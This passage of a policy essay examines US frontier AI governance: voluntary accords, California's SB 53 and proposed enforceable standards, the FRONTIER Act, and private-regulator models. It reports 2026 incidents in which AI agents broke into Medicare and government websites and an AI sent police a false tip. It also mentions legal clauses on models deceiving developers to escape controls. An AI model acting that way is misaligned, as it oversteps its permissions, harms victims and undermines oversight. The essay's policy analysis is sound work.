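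But a threat of this kind is a poor substitute for a law. Four days before the directive, Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order relied on broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The government was due to finish designing the framework by August 1, but as Conner points out, it still hadn't published it in mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Companies can't easily comply with a standard they haven't seen, and voters can't judge whether officials are applying it fairly. A government could use the same power as easily to punish a company it dislikes as to stop a dangerous model.

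### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another set of promises at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and for unintended hacking.
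- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters "this is a start", and the signatories left open turning the steps into law later. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

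The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it covers training as well as release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the models behind that summer's cyberattacks had not been released to the public. A government tester who gets a finished model 30 days before launch is too late to prevent an accident during its development.

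In other respects the accord is weaker than the 2024 testing agreements, under which a government institute ran tests and saw the results. Under the accord, companies may no longer be grading their own homework, to use Reich's comparison, but they hire the auditors and, as Görgen observes, no public authority receives the reports. Government testing can continue alongside the accord, so the companies haven't necessarily replaced one check with the other. Reich does not seem to have commented publicly on the accord or the June order.

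The administration itself soon wanted more than a moral obligation. In October Anthropic revealed that its AI had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide and had dealt improperly with government websites. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the White House then said companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional".

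### Speed against enforcement

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is that companies and government can set them up without waiting for legislation. Companies made the first promises within months of the White House asking, and government scientists were working with frontier models while Congress had passed no law regulating them. Early laws can also become outdated. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson dismissed an earlier congressional AI task force's recommendations as "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, Duball reports. If Congress had enacted them promptly, companies might now be following rules written for much weaker models.

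That argument depends on the government learning something and then acting on it. Reich's institute was supposed to inform the policymakers who would decide what to require. More than three years after the first commitments, Congress is still deadlocked, and the federal arrangements for testing models before release are still formally voluntary. Delay was easier to defend in 2023, when officials knew little about the models and the worst harms were hypothetical.

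Companies will also probably not volunteer the information that would embarrass them most. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. According to Görgen, the company told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox, and days later left the case off a list of incidents published with its own reporting protocol. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found intrusions by OpenAI's agents into websites of the US Commerce Department and the securities regulator that OpenAI itself had not noticed.

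Görgen also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. Common definitions would help and would address part of Reich's complaint about red teaming. But the problem in the Medicare case was the delay in telling the victim, which a shared reporting form would not have fixed. With a legal deadline, the delay could at least have been penalized, and California's SB 53 now sets such a deadline for some incidents.

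## What does Reich want democratic governments to do?

A legal deadline for reporting incidents is a small example of the rules Reich wants governments to impose. He regards protecting people as one of the primary purposes of democratic government. That is harder with frontier AI because it may be the first technology this important that companies have developed entirely outside the government's view. He also thinks governments don't want to repeat their failure on social media.

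In his FAR.AI talk, Reich described a staff retreat at the AISI where a colleague thanked everyone for giving up better-paid jobs in industry. Reich responded that they were working on the century's most consequential technology in "the distinctively authoritative and legitimate institutions of democratic government," and asked why anyone would prefer a startup. The joke contains a serious claim about who is entitled to decide. A company's engineers may understand a model better than any official does, and care as much about safety, but the people who would live with the consequences didn't choose those engineers and can't dismiss them.

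American voters elected a president who prefers to let AI companies police themselves, so federal reliance on self-governance is itself a democratic choice, which is awkward for the argument. One answer is that voters can judge that choice only if they can find out how it is working, and the September accord gives them little information.

### What "democratizing" AI means

According to the episode summary of his Pretrained interview, Reich "skewers" Silicon Valley's misuse of the phrase "democratizing AI". In the industry, the phrase usually means wider access, such as a free chatbot or a model that anyone can download. Access is worth having, but it gives users no say in how a company trains its AI or what risks it takes. Voters still want a public authority to set crash standards for cars, even though anyone can buy one.

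Access and public control can conflict. A company that lets everyone download a powerful model spreads access about as widely as possible, but makes it nearly impossible for anyone to withdraw the model, even a government elected to do so.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for "democratic governance" goes beyond access, because it would require frontier models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to evaluate every frontier model on time. The evaluations would be a real gain for the public, but companies would still decide whether to release their models.

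### California's transparency law

Reich's most concrete work on public rules has been in California. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a transparency report on each model they release. Developers that meet only the computing threshold publish a less detailed report.

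Each company writes its own framework, and the law doesn't specify what a good one contains. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for not following its framework. This is still self-governance, but the penalty makes it stronger than a voluntary commitment because a company can no longer drop a promise quietly. However, if a company promises very little, the state has little to enforce, and the fine is small for a company with billions in revenue.

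*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law's design as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can check. Later laws can then draw on what the state has learned.

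On September 25, 2026, Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley's School of Information, published a paper advising the California Department of Technology on how to implement these transparency requirements. Stanford HAI's one-sentence summary calls their recommendations "concrete" but doesn't list them, so it doesn't show whether Reich and Mulligan share other people's criticisms of the law.

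SB 53 requires the department to advise the Legislature, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine who has to obey the law. An earlier version of the bill would have let officials adjust them directly, but under the final version the department can only recommend changes. The Legislature also dropped a requirement for audits.

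The computing threshold is an imperfect guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the threshold would exclude the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) than similar American models. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build more capable models below the threshold.

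A definition based on what a model can do would be more accurate, but the developer might not know whether the law applied until it had finished training. The California Department of Technology has to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on computing power is simple and can be applied before training, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because the developer keeps the records.

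The revenue test has a more obvious gap. A lab could raise billions from investors, train a dangerous model and sell nothing, and the law would not treat it as a large developer. A state report in November 2026 recommended closing this gap by counting a company as large if it invests enough in AI research and development, whatever its revenue.

The reporting rule is narrow too. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Under the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a company's database and hurt nobody could easily fall outside both clauses. Rewriting the definition won't be simple. The Institute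 for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

### From disclosure to enforceable standards

California's Government Operations Agency wrote the November report after consulting the state's emergency office and four outside experts: Reich, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson. The report's proposals are therefore not necessarily Reich's.

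The proposals go well beyond SB 53. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set minimum safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training and development as well as at release. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incidents and have a verified way to shut their models down. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown itself. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

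The state-set standards would fix the main weakness of SB 53, because a company could no longer satisfy the law by keeping an undemanding promise. When he joined the group, Reich also said he hoped for independent testing. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), he said society needs "governance practices that establish trust in the technology" to benefit from AI, and that he wanted to speed up the science of testing.

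The least settled question is who would choose and pay the independent verifiers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who otherwise praised the report, noted that it leaves both decisions to the Legislature. His comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a selection of supporters' reactions that probably understates the criticism. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch to other agencies, and many of the ratings were far too generous. If AI companies hire their own verifiers, California could have the same problem in a system required by law. The state could avoid much of this problem by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a fee on all large developers.

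None of these proposals is law yet. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, says that starting in January he will work with the Legislature to enact standards, verification, fuller incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### A public body that experts run

Someone would have to write the standards and supervise the verifiers. Reich thinks democracies need public institutions devoted to science and partly insulated from party politics, and his example is the Federal Reserve. He wanted the AISI to be an institution of this kind, one that clearly belonged to the public and didn't serve one party or rivalry with other countries. He added that no institution can be completely insulated from politics.

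The AISI lacked two safeguards that protect the Federal Reserve, so a new commerce secretary could remake it within months. Members of the Fed's board serve terms of up to 14 years, which makes it hard for one president to replace them all, and the Fed funds itself instead of depending on an annual budget from Congress. A new federal body might struggle to get the same protection. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let the president remove members of two independent agencies while it considered their status, but described the Fed as a special case.

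Insulated experts are unelected, like the philanthropists and trustees whom *Just Giving* gives readers reason to distrust, but Congress sets the Federal Reserve's goals and can change them, and the Senate confirms its governors. An AI body could work similarly, with legislators deciding which risks are unacceptable and scientists deciding how to measure them. Reich's watermarking example has the same division of labour.

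He also wants governments to hear from civil society groups as well as companies. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consult academics, industry, open-source developers and other government bodies. The list isn't exclusive, but it omits groups that represent people outside the field. Companies can afford to attend every workshop, so a government that simply lets anyone take part will mostly hear from them.

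### Is it good for democracy to lag behind?

Reich thinks democracy should lag behind the technological frontier, and he called this lag "a feature, not a bug". That view is hard to reconcile with his worry about social media, because governments did wait for social media to mature and spread, and he considers the result a failure.

The two views are compatible if he means that governments should wait and then act promptly. By his own account, AI has already spread widely enough. But he also said its capabilities were still changing rapidly, and a company that dislikes regulation can always cite that as a reason to wait longer.

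More seriously, frontier AI can cause harm before it spreads at all. The 2026 break-ins happened while several companies were testing their agents, some built on unreleased models, so a legislature that waited for a public release would have been too late. Lag is a good policy for the details of regulation, such as which test to use for a particular risk, but a bad one for powers that take years to set up and that a government may need at short notice, such as inspection or emergency shutdown. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would also apply before that technology has matured, so anyone who favours it has to accept at least one exception to Reich's rule.

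### How policy changes

Reich described two patterns of policy change, which he admitted were simplistic. In one, governments take small steps, such as Europe's AI Act and the safety institutes. He thought in 2025 that AI was in the second or third year of a policy window lasting about a decade. In the other pattern, politicians have to be seen to act after a catastrophe, as they did with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks. He said "it's perverse to wish for a catastrophe", but added that history suggests one may come first. He therefore urged AI safety experts to prepare dramatic regulatory plans in advance, and thought far fewer people were doing this than working on small steps.

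The state laws fit his first pattern. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with newer ones in New York and Illinois, and all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, and Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar ideas in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks despite federal opposition to state regulation. California passed SB 53 before any of the 2026 break-ins, so legislators can take at least small steps without a disaster.

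California's next move looks more like Reich's second pattern. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom issued his September order amid alarm about rogue AI and revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Reich recommends having plans ready in advance, and the alarm gave Newsom a reason to return to this one. But the break-ins were nowhere near a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one, so if the November proposals become law, it will have taken only a frightening near miss to get them passed.

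Congress also had a plan ready in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. Under the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), licensed independent organisations would review the largest developers' safety frameworks and how well they reduce detected risks. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill went from discussion draft to introduction in only seven weeks. Trahan has since revised it, but Congress hasn't passed it, and the White House responded to the same incidents with a voluntary accord. Evidently, a ready plan also needs officials who want to use it, and neither of Reich's patterns explains where such officials come from.

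His advice also carries a risk. A plan that experts write in advance will probably be better than one that legislators improvise in a panic, but if it can pass only while legislators are frightened, it will get less of the public argument that makes a law democratic. The Patriot Act is a discouraging example. Some of its surveillance powers had expiry dates, and Congress kept extending them for years. Publishing the plans well before any emergency would help, since opponents could criticise them while people had time to listen.

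### If government is too slow or knows too little

Many people in the industry think government shouldn't do this work. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found founders and investors delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. Their self-interest is obvious, but the practical objection is a good one. Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and those companies release new models faster than legislatures pass laws.

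Governments also have trouble keeping the experts they find. The Carnegie report on SB 53 notes that by the time it was published, one of its writers, Tino Cuéllar, had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, had moved to OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, had gone to California's emergency office, so some experts do move into government, but the companies can pay far more.

One way to use the industry's knowledge is to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to it. FINRA writes rules, inspects and fines its members, and can bar individuals from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves most changes to its rules and can overturn its penalties.

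An AI version would keep much of what Reich wants. Membership would be compulsory, the public's representatives would have the final say, and an engineer who behaved recklessly could lose their career, a professional penalty he finds missing in AI. It could also pay industry salaries, because its members would fund it.

The public would lose some direct control, since a private body isn't subject to the same open-records laws as an agency. The small number of frontier labs is a bigger problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm matters much to it. A body for frontier labs would have perhaps a dozen members, and two or three of them would provide most of its money and expertise. It would need a majority of directors from outside the industry. It would also need a federal supervisor with enough technical staff to know when to overrule it, so the government would have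 to build up its own expertise anyway.

Opt-in private governance would give developers more freedom. Ball proposed a version of it in 2025, before he joined OpenAI. Government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that met their standards. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. The private bodies could update their standards much faster than a legislature could, and government could withdraw authorisation from any body that was lax.

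This scheme gives up much more of the accountability Reich wants. A reckless developer could stay out, and certified developers would be harder to sue, even though a lawsuit is one of the few ways an injured person can hold a company accountable without waiting for a regulator. Private bodies that compete for developers' business would also be tempted to be lenient. The liability shield might be worth granting if it brought in every frontier lab and the standards were strict, but the labs would have most of the bargaining power because the scheme would fail without them.

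Hadfield, Reich's fellow adviser, has long argued for a compulsory version. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), she and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require each AI company to choose one and buy oversight from it. California has moved in this direction. SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, set up a framework for independent organisations that can verify the safety of AI models, and the November report recommends making independent verification mandatory.
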